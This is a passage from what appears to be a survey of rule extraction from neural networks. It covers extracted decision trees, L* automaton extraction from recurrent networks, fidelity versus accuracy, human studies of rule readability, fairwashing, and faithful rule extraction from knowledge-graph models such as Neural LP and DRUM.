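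Extracted trees can vary between training runs even when their fidelity is high. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights and extracted a tree from each. In one setting on the hospital data, the trees had 98% fidelity on average, but all ten gave the same answer on only 59% of test cases. The networks differed, and small changes near the top of a tree can alter everything below it. Someone using one of these trees to study hospital readmissions might have reached different conclusions with another.

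### Automata from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks can read sequences of any length, such as words or strings of digits. They read one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, the state vector, after each one. The natural readable counterpart is a finite automaton, which also reads one symbol at a time but has only a fixed number of states. A table gives the next state for every state and symbol, and the automaton accepts or rejects a string depending on the state it ends in.

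Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton by asking two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a string belongs to the language, the set of strings the automaton should accept. An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the reply must include a counterexample, a string the proposed automaton misclassifies.

Suppose the language consists of all strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. L* begins with membership queries for the empty string, "0" and "1". All three belong to the language, so it builds an automaton with one state that accepts everything. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "000". Further queries show that "0" and "00" must lead to different states, because adding a 0 to "0" gives a string in the language but adding a 0 to "00" does not. L* ends with four states. Three of them record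 whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth is a dead state for strings that already contain "000".

Asking questions makes the problem much easier. According to *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed list of examples is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. With both kinds of query, L* runs in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states.

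Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained recurrent network to answer the queries. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to check. Testing random strings is one approximation, but it rarely finds a counterexample once the proposed automaton is nearly right.

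Their alternative builds a second automaton by dividing the space of the network's possible state vectors into a few regions and treating each region as a state. Whenever this automaton and L*'s proposal classify a string differently, the method runs the string through the network. If L*'s proposal is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the region automaton is wrong, one of its regions must contain vectors that behave differently, so the method splits that region. The search ends when the two automata agree on every string, which a program can check exactly. Because the method uses state vectors, it is not purely pedagogical. Zhou mentions a separate category, "compositional", for most methods that extract automata.

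Every counterexample found in this way is real. But the two automata can agree while both differ from the network. In one experiment, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

There are theoretical reasons to expect such failures. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recurrent networks, whether they are equivalent. The networks in the proof assign a number to each string and calculate with unlimited precision, so they can simulate any computer program. The proof constructs two networks that differ only if a given program eventually halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the result to comparing such a network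 with an automaton.

Real networks have limited precision and therefore finitely many states, so an exact check is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. A state vector with 50 entries has about 10¹⁵ combinations even if each entry can take only two values. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021) explains that testing can also guarantee equivalence if the size of the automaton is known in advance. For a trained network, that size is usually unknown.

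The approximation still worked well on simple languages. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on small random automata and recovered the original language exactly in 36 cases. They also trained two networks to recognise strings with balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, but each new counterexample typically let L* add one more level. The extracted automata handled eight levels and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When random testing replaced the region method, the automata handled only two or three levels and agreed on 87% and 94%.

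### Zhou's dilemma in numbers

Zhou's fidelity-accuracy dilemma arises wherever the network is wrong. Suppose a network misclassifies 10 of 100 test cases. Rules with perfect fidelity copy all ten errors, so their accuracy is also 90%. Rules that correct four of the errors and otherwise agree with the network have 94% accuracy and 96% fidelity.

However, 96% fidelity does not imply 94% accuracy. If the task has two possible answers and the four disagreements fall on cases the network got right, the rules are 86% accurate. Each disagreement then lowers both fidelity and accuracy, so the two goals don't conflict.

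On promoters, TREPAN's tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of test cases, and the tree was 3.0 percentage points less accurate. The tree must therefore have corrected the network on about 5.7% of cases and introduced new errors on about 8.7%. The same calculation gives 1.6% and 4.3% for heart disease, 2.5% and 5.2% for protein coding, and 1.4% and 2.8% for voting. In all four tasks, most of the disagreements were new errors, so a better tree could have improved both fidelity and accuracy. Zhou's conflict between the two applies only to the corrections. Corrections made up most of the disagreements for KBANN's promoter rules, which left out most of the network's mistakes.

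Zhou proposes judging rules by accuracy when the goal is to find good rules, and by fidelity when the goal is to explain the network. KBANN mainly serves to find good rules, since Towell and Shavlik wanted to improve an expert's rules. L* extraction and NN2Rules, which copies the network exactly, serve to explain the network. TREPAN is harder to place because its node score rewards only agreement with the network, which suits explanation, but Craven and Shavlik also cite the trees' accuracy as a reason to use it.

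The distinction still helps to sort newer work. Similar methods extract rules from tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) observe that earlier studies of these methods compared the rules on predictive performance and neglected fidelity.

High fidelity is a poor guide for someone who only wants good rules. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula accounted for 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 78% for a linear formula fitted directly to the costs. Learning from the network's predictions made the readable model worse here, whereas it made TREPAN's trees better, so it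 is worth training a readable model directly on the data before extracting one from the network.

### What fidelity on a test set leaves unknown

A test set gives only an estimate of fidelity, and only for cases like those in the set. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. The definition of a valid address therefore had 100% fidelity to the network on both sets. Their method soon refuted that definition as a description of the network by finding that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which have no @ sign. After 400 seconds, the method still had not produced a usable automaton for this network.

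Rules can also match a network's answers while relying on different features. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two features, x1 and x2, that always have the same value in the data. The model uses only x2 and the extracted rule uses only x1. Fidelity is 100% on this data, but it drops sharply once the features vary independently. If x1 were a medical symptom and x2 the hospital that recorded it, a doctor reading the rule would not see that the model relies on the hospital.

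Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this effect on real data by extracting explanations of a five-layer network from one group of people and testing them on another, such as defendants from a different state. The fidelity of rule sets from MUSE, an existing method, fell from 75% to 59% on bail decisions, from 66% to 51% on school graduation and from 79% to 61% on diabetes diagnosis. They then built rule sets to withstand the worst of a range of small changes to the inputs. The fidelity of the best of these fell only from 82% to 77% on bail, from 73% to 71% on graduation and from 84% to 78% on diabetes. Much of MUSE's drop therefore came from how it chose its rules.

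TREPAN has some protection against this problem. Because it draws each feature separately, many of its invented cases would have different values for x1 and x2, and the network's answers would indicate that it relies on x2. A tree fitted only to the original data lacks this evidence. But the protection depends on how many cases TREPAN invents. With 303 patients, most of the 1,000 cases used to choose even the first question are invented, while the protein-coding data include more than 1,000 real examples, so the first question needs no invented ones. Drawing features separately also produces combinations that never occur in reality, and the tree may use some of its 15 questions to imitate the network on those cases.

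One way to check which features matter is to rank them by importance in both the network and the rules, then compare the rankings. Bonasera and Carrizosa call this kind of agreement internal fidelity, and call matching answers external fidelity. Comparing the rankings would expose the rule that uses x1 in place of x2, but importance scores can mislead when features are correlated.

Average fidelity can also hide local failures. A tree with 95% fidelity might agree with the network everywhere except at one leaf, which receives 10% of the cases and matches the network only half the time. *ReasonX* (2026), a system for reasoning about decision trees, therefore attaches a separate fidelity estimate to each leaf. When one class is rare, it also helps to calculate fidelity for each class. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes this approach alongside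 the common practice of comparing outputs overall.

Whether a tree is faithful enough also depends on its purpose. *ShapShift* (2026) uses trees to explain why a model's average prediction changes from one population to another. Trees grown in the usual way were often unusable because they left too much of the change unexplained, so the method chooses questions to directly reduce the unexplained part.

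Sampling alone cannot guarantee that an extracted tree matches the model on every input, unless the model has a simple form. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that queries can recover a model exactly if it is a decision tree. For tree ensembles, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work by Vidal and Schiffer, who showed how to convert any ensemble into the smallest single tree that gives identical outputs. They also proved that even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble on every input is NP-hard.

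## Whether people understand the extracted rules

Extraction papers usually measure readability by counting rules and conditions, without asking any readers. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) uses rule count, but acknowledges that readability also depends on the application and the reader's expectations. Michael Pazzani objected in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim take up this criticism in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018).

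Researchers have since run such studies, but the tasks differed. Some participants predicted a model's answer from its rules, some checked an answer the researchers supplied, and others only said which of two rules they found more believable. A rule set can score well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

### Size and reading time

Johan Huysmans and colleagues ran one of the first tests in 2011, comparing decision tables, decision trees and rules for credit scoring. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions and gives the answer for each. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports that people using the tables did significantly better on accuracy, speed and confidence, and voted them the easiest to use. Larger models led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers. However, Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that this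 relationship was weaker in parts of the study, and that nobody knows how familiar the participants were with the subject. *RuleMatrix* (2018) also cites research that disputes the advantage of tables. A table, a tree and a list of rules can all express the same logic, so if the format affects readers, the number of rules doesn't fully measure how readable a model is.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, who used rule sets to make predictions from credit-card data. Rule sets from the paper's method, which favours small models, took less than half as long to use as those from two older programs, CBA and Ripper. The method also produces more compactly written rules, so the number of rules may not explain the whole difference.

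In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured the effects of several kinds of complexity separately. They hand-wrote rule sets that recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A typical rule recommended certain food groups depending on the weather and the alien's mood. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether changing one fact would change whether the recommendation was right. The table shows how many seconds each change in the rules' complexity added to the time taken to answer correctly, as estimated by their statistical model.

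| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more concept, such as a recurring combination of conditions | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Checking an answer instead of predicting it | 10.5 | 4.1 |
| Judging the effect of a changed fact instead of predicting | 21.0 | 13.7 |

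The last two rows come from the experiment on length. New concepts had a statistically significant effect for both meals and medicines, length for only one of them, and repetition for neither. A new concept slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines did. A rule count doesn't capture this, because a line that introduces a concept counts the same as any other line.

Lage and colleagues found that readers were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring combination of conditions each time than when a separate line defined it and the other rules used its name. They had expected the opposite, and suggest that readers may lose time finding two lines instead of one. If so, rule sets that build on intermediate concepts, as KBANN's do, may be slower to use than expected for their length, although a biologist who already knows what "minus-10" means would not have to learn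 a new concept.

None of the changes to the rule sets had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, and they analysed data from only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others failed practice questions. The study therefore measures how long capable readers need for a rule set of about ten lines, but not how many people could use one at all or how readers would manage with several hundred rules.

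The order of the rules can matter too. In a decision list, each rule applies only if none of the rules above it does, so a reader who wants to apply the fifth rule must first rule out the other four. The usual count of conditions omits these implicit ones. The rules in a decision set can be read independently. In a 2016 study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, summarised by Muggleton and colleagues, people answered questions about decision sets faster and more accurately than questions about decision lists. With decision sets, they were also three times as accurate at describing in writing which cases belonged to a class.

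On this evidence, counting rules and conditions is a reasonable way to estimate how long people will take to apply them when the rules share the same form and vocabulary. Counting is much less reliable for comparing a tree with a table, or rules about familiar features with rules about newly defined ones.

### Whether the rules teach people anything

Muggleton and colleagues propose measuring a program's comprehensibility by how accurately people classify new cases after studying it briefly, without seeing it again. They define C(S, P) as the average accuracy of a group of people S after studying program P. The result depends on the readers, so a program can be comprehensible to computer scientists but not to doctors.

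The same idea gives a test of whether a learned program is worth reading. Let E be a set of examples and M(E) the program that a machine learns from them. The program passes if C(S, M(E)) is higher than C(S, E), that is, if people classify new cases better after reading the program than after studying the examples. Donald Michie called this "ultra-strong" machine learning in 1988. His weaker criteria required only that a machine predict better with more data and that it express what it has learned in symbols.

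Muggleton and colleagues tested 43 cognitive-science students who knew the logic programming language Prolog. The students saw invented chemical reactions whose hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent": two substances react if a third one links them in the right way. Twenty-two of them first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. After reading the rules that Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, had learned, the same 21 averaged 5.24. Students who saw the rules without first attempting the problem averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different.

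The improvement is large, but the starting score was suspiciously low. Five of the seven questions had yes/no answers, so guessing on those alone would have given about 2.5 correct answers. Presumably many students declined to guess. If so, part of the gain came from their greater willingness to answer. The students also knew Prolog, so the result is weak evidence of how a doctor or a judge would cope with the same rules.

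An experiment with 78 other students from the same university tested more directly whether shorter programs are easier to understand, using four family relations. Without a helper concept, "great-grandparent" takes eight rules with three conditions each, because every link in the chain can be a mother or a father. Defining "parent" first reduces this to three rules with five conditions in total. The only sign that the shorter programs helped was a gain of 1.6 points out of seven, which was not quite significant (p = 0.09). It appeared only among students who saw meaningless labels instead of "mother" and "father" and did not have to name the relation before answering.

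"Ancestor" was the hardest relation, although it needs only four short rules. Two of them are recursive, meaning they use "ancestor" in its own definition. Averaged over all versions, students answered about 4.2 of 7 questions correctly for "ancestor" and 6.2 for "great-grandparent". Fatigue may account for part of the gap, since "ancestor" always came last. Still, only 32 of the 78 students could say what the four rules meant, while 54 recognised "great-grandparent".

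### Correct rules that make people worse

Learned rules can also harm people's performance. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) defines the effect of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it, and a harmful explanation as one with a negative effect. The study tested explanations on noughts and crosses disguised as a game of capturing territories on islands, because many participants would already have known how to play the ordinary game well. Three earlier trials with the ordinary game had found no consistent effect.

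Their program had learned correct strategies for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule uses "pairs", which are two of a player's marks in a line whose third cell is empty. The player must make a move that leaves them with exactly two pairs and the opponent with none, so the opponent can block only one. The three-move rule is much harder to follow. The player must create exactly one pair, wait for the opponent to block it, and still be able to reach a position that satisfies the two-move rule.

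The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group. Everyone practised on nine positions and learned the correct answers, but only one group also received explanations, in words and pictures, based on the learned rules. On a later test, the explanations made no difference for one-move wins. They improved performance on two-move wins (p = 0.028) but worsened it on three-move wins (p = 0.005). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the explanations had no effect. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit, because correcting for the three types of position tested requires p to be below about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets that threshold. A separate sample of 13 students was too small to show a significant effect either way.

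Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window", meaning that an explanation helps only if people can learn it and applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem from scratch. The one-move rule, "make a move that wins", saves no work, and the three-move rule is too hard to learn because it takes seven clauses when written out in full.

To estimate the limit, the researchers model a learner as searching through all the programs that could be right. In this game a clause follows one of four templates, each with up to three slots, and each slot takes one of two basic concepts. That gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses and 32ⁿ programs of n clauses, or about a thousand programs with two clauses, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. Participants' written accounts of their strategies suggested a limit of two clauses for the online group and four for the students.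 However, the researchers estimated these limits in the same experiment that was supposed to test them, so the window remains a hypothesis.

Even where the explanations helped, few people could put the strategy into words. Among online participants' answers about two-move wins, 2 of 37 from those who had received explanations described the strategy well, compared with 1 of 33 from those who had not. Nobody in either group described the three-move strategy well. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) extends the same measure to the order of teaching, which may matter here.

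The harmful explanation had only seven clauses, which is worrying because that would be very readable by the standards of most rule extraction papers. TREPAN's tree for protein coding had 36 conditions, and nobody tested whether biologists made better predictions after reading it.

### Longer rules can be more convincing

People can follow a rule without believing it. Anyone could apply the rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, but nobody would accept it. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility, which is how likely a user is to accept a model.

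Researchers showed crowdsourcing workers pairs of rules, one longer than the other, and asked which was more plausible. The two rules usually fitted the data about equally well. In one pair, the shorter rule identified an edible mushroom by its smell of anise alone, and the longer one by its broad gills, smooth stalk, single ring and brown spores. The researchers collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs and calculated Kendall's τ, a correlation that ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive here if people preferred longer rules. It was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for the quality of life in cities, and close to zero for traffic accidents and films, so none of the four topics showed a preference for short rules.

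People may prefer longer rules because they misread "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means both groups together, so a reader may think that an extra condition makes a rule cover more cases, when it makes the rule cover fewer. The researchers repeated the experiment with screening questions that excluded people who made this mistake. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but persisted for mushrooms (0.28). The screening also removed many more participants than before, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

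A better reason to prefer longer rules is that they can contain more useful information. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants in a zoo, but it leaves out their size, ears and tusks. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. Familiarity with the topic also seems to matter. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students compared models and found larger ones more understandable on a topic they probably knew something about, but less understandable on an unfamiliar one.

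Plausibility is also a poor guide to how well the data support a rule. In another experiment, workers saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the second for 29 of 55 (53%). The first percentage is far more reliable because it is based on 18 times as many films. Across all pairs, workers tended to favour the rule with the higher percentage (τ = 0.24), but the number of films had no significant effect. People could overrate rules from the small branches of an extracted tree for the same reason.

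### Faithful rules that hide what the model does

A convincing set of rules can lead people to trust a model that they would reject if they knew how it worked. Suppose a model denies bail to every defendant from one ethnic group and grants it to everyone else. If 95% of the defendants in that group are unemployed and 95% of the others have jobs, the rule "deny bail if unemployed" has 95% fidelity. The rule has only one condition, and many people would find it more acceptable than what the model does.

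In a 2020 study with human users, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani found that high-fidelity rule-based explanations led users to trust a model they would otherwise have rejected. Deliberately misleading users in this way is called fairwashing. The owner of an unfair model looks for rules that closely match its answers but appear fair, then presents them as an explanation of the model.

Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of software that advises doctors. Very detailed explanations increased trust but made users rely on the software too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but lowered trust.

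Tests of comprehension would not reveal that the bail model's decisions depend on ethnicity. People who had read the unemployment rule could predict those decisions with 95% accuracy, so they would appear to understand the model well. The participants who checked recommendations for aliens were comparing an answer with the rules, and a bail applicant's lawyer could do the same without noticing anything wrong. Checking the rules against the model requires access to the model, and preferably cases in which employment and ethnicity would lead to different decisions. The rule always grants bail to employed defendants from the disadvantaged group, while the model always denies it, so the rule's fidelity for these defendants is zero.

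## Rules read off knowledge-graph models: Neural LP and DRUM

The bail rules describe one defendant at a time, but many facts connect two things, such as a drug and a disease. A knowledge graph stores facts of this kind. *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot, 2023) describes it as a collection of factual triples, each stating a relation between two entities. For example, "Ann is Ben's mother" becomes mother(Ann, Ben). Knowledge graphs are always incomplete, so a common task is to predict the missing facts.

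Suppose a graph contains brother(Tom, Ann) and mother(Ann, Ben), but not the fact that Tom is Ben's uncle. The missing fact follows from the rule

uncle(x, y) if brother(x, z) and mother(z, y).

This is a chain rule, because its conditions form a path from x to y, here through z. The rule contains no people's names, so it also works for families outside the training data.

The traditional way to judge such a rule is to count its correct predictions. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) defines a rule's confidence as the share of its predictions that are correct. But knowledge graphs do not store negative facts. If a rule predicts that Emmanuel Macron speaks English because he works for the EU, and the graph does not list English among his languages, nobody can tell from the graph whether the rule is wrong or the graph is incomplete. Instead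 of counting, Neural LP and DRUM learn the confidences along with the rules.

### How Neural LP learns and lists rules

*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural LP, which represents each relation as a matrix with one row and one column per entity. In the brother matrix, the entry in Tom's row and Ann's column is 1 if the graph lists Tom as Ann's brother, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the brother matrix by the mother matrix gives a matrix whose entry in Tom's row and Ben's column is the number of people z such that Tom is z's brother and z is Ben's mother. If that number is positive, the rule that a mother's brother is an uncle applies to Tom and Ben.

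Ideally, the model would learn a separate confidence for every possible chain. But a graph with 237 relations, each of which a chain can follow in either direction, has about 106 million possible chains of three steps. Neural LP therefore learns a weight for each relation at each step. For chains of two steps, the scores are

(a₁·M₁ + a₂·M₂ + …) × (b₁·M₁ + b₂·M₂ + …),

where M₁, M₂ and so on are the relation matrices, the a's are the weights at the first step and the b's are the weights at the second. These are attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 at each step. A recurrent network chooses them for each relation that the model has to predict, and training adjusts the network so that known facts get high scores. A further set of attention weights lets a step build on any earlier result, so the model can also learn chains shorter than the maximum.

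Multiplying out the brackets produces every two-step chain, each with a confidence equal to the product of its two weights. A candidate fact's score is the sum, over all chains, of the chain's confidence times the number of matching paths in the graph. To list the rules, Yang and colleagues follow the same calculation. They start with an empty chain of confidence 1, multiply by the relevant attention weights at each step, and record which relation each weight belongs to.

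Neural LP does well on entities it has never seen. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing every training fact that shared an entity with the test facts. On a difficult graph of general knowledge, Neural LP still ranked the right answer in its top ten for 28% of the queries. TransE did so for 0.5%, because it learns a list of numbers for each entity and has no learned numbers for new ones.

The listed rules are easy to read but can be misleading if taken as logic. The highest-rated rule for where a person got married goes from the person's nationality to a place inside that country. Its confidence is 1.00 only because Yang and colleagues divide all confidences for a relation by the largest one. Read literally, the rule implies that every French citizen got married in every town in France, so it makes sense only as a weak reason for ranking French towns above others.

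### DRUM's criticism

Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, showed that assigning weights step by step forces false rules into the list. Suppose that x can be y's uncle in two ways, as the brother of y's mother or as the husband of y's aunt. The model needs "brother" and "husband" at the first step, and "mother" and "aunt" at the second. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at the first step and 0.7 and 0.3 at the second, the four chains get these confidences:

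| | mother (0.7) | aunt (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| brother (0.6) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| husband (0.4) | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Two incorrect rules for "uncle" have higher confidence than the correct rule, which is that the husband of y's aunt is y's uncle. One incorrect rule uses the husband of y's mother, who is normally y's father, and the other uses the brother of y's aunt, who may be y's father.

Other weights would not solve the problem, because the table always has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other. The confidences of the two correct rules therefore have the same product as those of the two false ones, so the model always rates at least one false rule at least as high as the weaker correct rule. Sadeghian and colleagues prove more generally that if the only two correct rules have three steps each and no parts in common, the model also learns at least two false rules with at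 least the confidence of the weaker correct one. For Neural LP, the theorem applies to rules of the maximum length.

DRUM addresses this by adding up several such tables, each with its own weights. One table can put all its weight on "brother" and "mother", and another on "husband" and "aunt", so the false combinations get none. With one table per rule, DRUM can represent any set of chain rules without introducing extra rules. The experiments used at most four tables per relation, so some mixing could remain.

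The extra tables also improved predictions. With rules of up to three steps on a graph of family relations, Neural LP ranked the right answer first for 80% of queries. DRUM did so for 85% with one table and 91% with four.

To compare the rules themselves, Sadeghian and colleagues asked two computer science students to read each system's rules in order of confidence and mark the first one that looked wrong. The students did not know which system produced which list. The table shows how many correct rules came before the first error, for rules of up to two steps.

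| Relation | Neural LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| father | 2 | 5 |
| sister | 3 | 10 |
| uncle | 6 | 6 |

DRUM's rule lists look better than Neural LP's, but the evidence is limited to three relations and two annotators. The students also judged the rules only for accuracy, not for fidelity to the model. For example, one of Neural LP's top three rules for "son" was that x is y's son if x is y's brother, which is wrong about families but may describe the model correctly.

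### Soundness and completeness

Fidelity is a serious problem for both systems. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) showed that the rules listed for Neural LP can derive facts that the model does not predict and miss facts that it does predict. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to DRUM.

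On every possible data set, sound rules derive only facts that the model predicts, and complete rules derive all of them. Faithful rules are both sound and complete. The rules are written in Datalog, a standard language for if-then rules with variables. Chain rules are one kind of Datalog rule.

Suppose a model predicts illnesses, and its only chain for this purpose is

diagnosis(x, y) if contact(x, z) and diagnosis(z, y).

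Each matching path adds 0.3 to the score, and the model accepts a prediction if the score exceeds 0.5. If Alice has been in contact with one flu patient, her score for flu is 0.3 and the model does not predict flu. With two such contacts, her score is 0.6 and it does. A rule list that includes the chain rule is therefore unsound, because the rule predicts flu after only one contact. Removing the rule makes the list incomplete, since no remaining rule accounts for the model's prediction after two contacts.

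No set of Datalog rules can fix this. Any rules that derive Alice's flu from her contact with two patients, Bob and Carol, without naming either patient must also derive it when Bob is her only contact, although the model does not. This is because if we replace Carol with Bob throughout the data, every rule that applied before still applies, since Datalog cannot require two variables to stand for different people. Wang and colleagues use an argument of this form to prove that some DRUM models have no faithful Datalog description.

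DRUM's extraction method lists every chain whose confidence exceeds a chosen cut-off. Wang and colleagues prove that the list is sound if the cut-off is at least as high as the model's threshold for accepting a prediction. One matching path is then enough for the model to accept the fact, and further paths can only add to the score. With a lower cut-off, the list can include unsound rules, and no cut-off guarantees completeness.

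Wang and colleagues trained DRUM on 12 data sets, listed the rules at the safe cut-off, and counted how many of the model's predictions these rules derived. The rules never derived more than 6.25% of the predictions, and in several cases they derived none. Almost all the predictions came from combinations of paths that no listed rule described.

As with Craven's unit, an empty rule set can have high fidelity, which could easily hide this failure. The family graph has 3,007 people and 12 relations, so about 108 million facts are possible, and the data contain 28,356 of them. An empty rule set would therefore agree with an accurate model on more than 99.9% of possible facts.

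### Exact rules and their price

Wang and colleagues solve the problem by letting rules state that two variables stand for different entities. The flu model then has an exact description:

diagnosis(x, y) if contact(x, z₁) and diagnosis(z₁, y) and contact(x, z₂) and diagnosis(z₂, y) and z₁ ≠ z₂.

Their algorithm does this for any DRUM model. It first calculates the total weight of each chain and how many matching paths would be enough on their own. It then tries all combinations of path counts up to those limits and writes a rule for each one whose total exceeds the threshold. Suppose the flu model also has a chain through colleagues, with a weight of 0.15 per path. Two contacts with flu are enough, as are four colleagues with flu, or one contact and two colleagues. Every other sufficient combination includes one of these three.

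The resulting rules are always sound and complete, but the algorithm is far too slow for most models. Twelve relations give 600 possible chains of up to two steps. Even if the algorithm only considered whether each chain has a matching path, there would be 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 181 digits.

A second algorithm avoids this problem by explaining only the predictions on a given data set. For each prediction, it finds the paths that exist in the data and turns them into a rule. The rules are sound on any data and derive every prediction on the given data set, and the algorithm took less than three minutes in the experiments. However, the model may make predictions on new data that the rules do not derive. Wang and colleagues also say that the rules can be hard to interpret because they contain so many conditions.

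The alternative is to simplify the model. The variant MMDRUM counts only the strongest path, so a second flu contact makes no difference. The chain rules above the threshold then describe the model exactly. A less restrictive variant, SMDRUM, takes the strongest path in each of DRUM's tables and adds the results, so it can still combine different kinds of evidence, such as Alice's symptoms and her contacts. An exact set of rules exists for SMDRUM too, but on one data set the extraction had not finished after three hours.

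Wang and colleagues measured the loss in performance on 13 data sets using the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the true facts and makes few false predictions. MMDRUM was within two points of DRUM on seven data sets and about four points better on family relations. It was 6 to 14 points worse on the four data sets from WordNet, a database of relations between words, and on one small data set it scored 32 to DRUM's 85. Giving up path counting may therefore do no harm or make the model much less accurate, and it is hard to know which without trying. Tena Cucala and colleagues found that a modified Neural LP whose rules are guaranteed to be sound and complete performed about as well as the original on several benchmarks.

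A faithful rule can still be false. One of MMDRUM's ten highest-rated rules for the family data is

uncle(x, y) if brother(x, z) and uncle(z, y).

The brother of Ben's uncle may be Ben's father. The rule nevertheless states exactly what the model does.

### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks are another popular way to predict missing facts. They give each entity a list of numbers and repeatedly update it using the numbers of neighbouring entities. Wang and colleagues point to research on soundness and completeness for these networks too. Negative weights, which DRUM does not have, make both properties harder to establish.

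Suppose a network predicts that a person smokes if her score exceeds 0.5. Each friend who smokes adds 0.6, and each friend who runs subtracts 0.2. The rule "x smokes if x has a friend who smokes" is unsound for this network, because a person with one friend who smokes and another who runs scores only 0.4. Adding conditions to the rule does not help, because a Datalog rule can require certain facts to be present but cannot require others to be absent. For any such rule, adding enough friends who run brings the score below the threshold while the rule still applies. This network therefore has no sound Datalog rule for smoking, even if its predictions are highly accurate.

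The difficulty disappears if the network is monotonic, meaning that new facts never cancel a prediction. A network is monotonic if no weight is negative and no unit's output falls when its input rises. If it also uses only the largest contribution from an entity's neighbours instead of the sum, as MMDRUM does, the number of neighbours no longer matters and Datalog can describe the network exactly. Each prediction then depends on a limited number of facts, because each update needs only one neighbour per contribution and the number of updates is fixed. Only finitely many patterns of facts have that size, and each one that is sufficient for a prediction becomes a rule, though the list of rules may still be far too long to read.

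### GLIDR and the choice of extraction method

GLIDR, by Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025), is a newer system for differentiable inductive logic programming, in which a program learns logical rules by gradually adjusting numerical weights. Its rules can branch and form loops. For each pair of variables in a rule, the model has a set of weights over the possible relations, including an option for "no condition".

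To test a possible fact, GLIDR keeps a list of candidate entities for each variable and uses the conditions to narrow it down. When several conditions apply to the same variable, the strictest one determines the result. According to Johnson and colleagues, this prevents the model from counting paths, at least after every slot has converged to a single relation.

Often more than one relation in a slot has substantial weight. If these are "aunt" and "uncle", the slot behaves roughly like "aunt or uncle", and someone has to decide what to write in the rule. The simplest method is to take the relation with the highest weight. Another is to list the top relations until their combined weight reaches a set level, and join them with "or". Johnson and colleagues tried several methods and found that none worked best across all rules. They suggest searching for a good extraction of each rule instead.

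The second method produced this rule from the family data:

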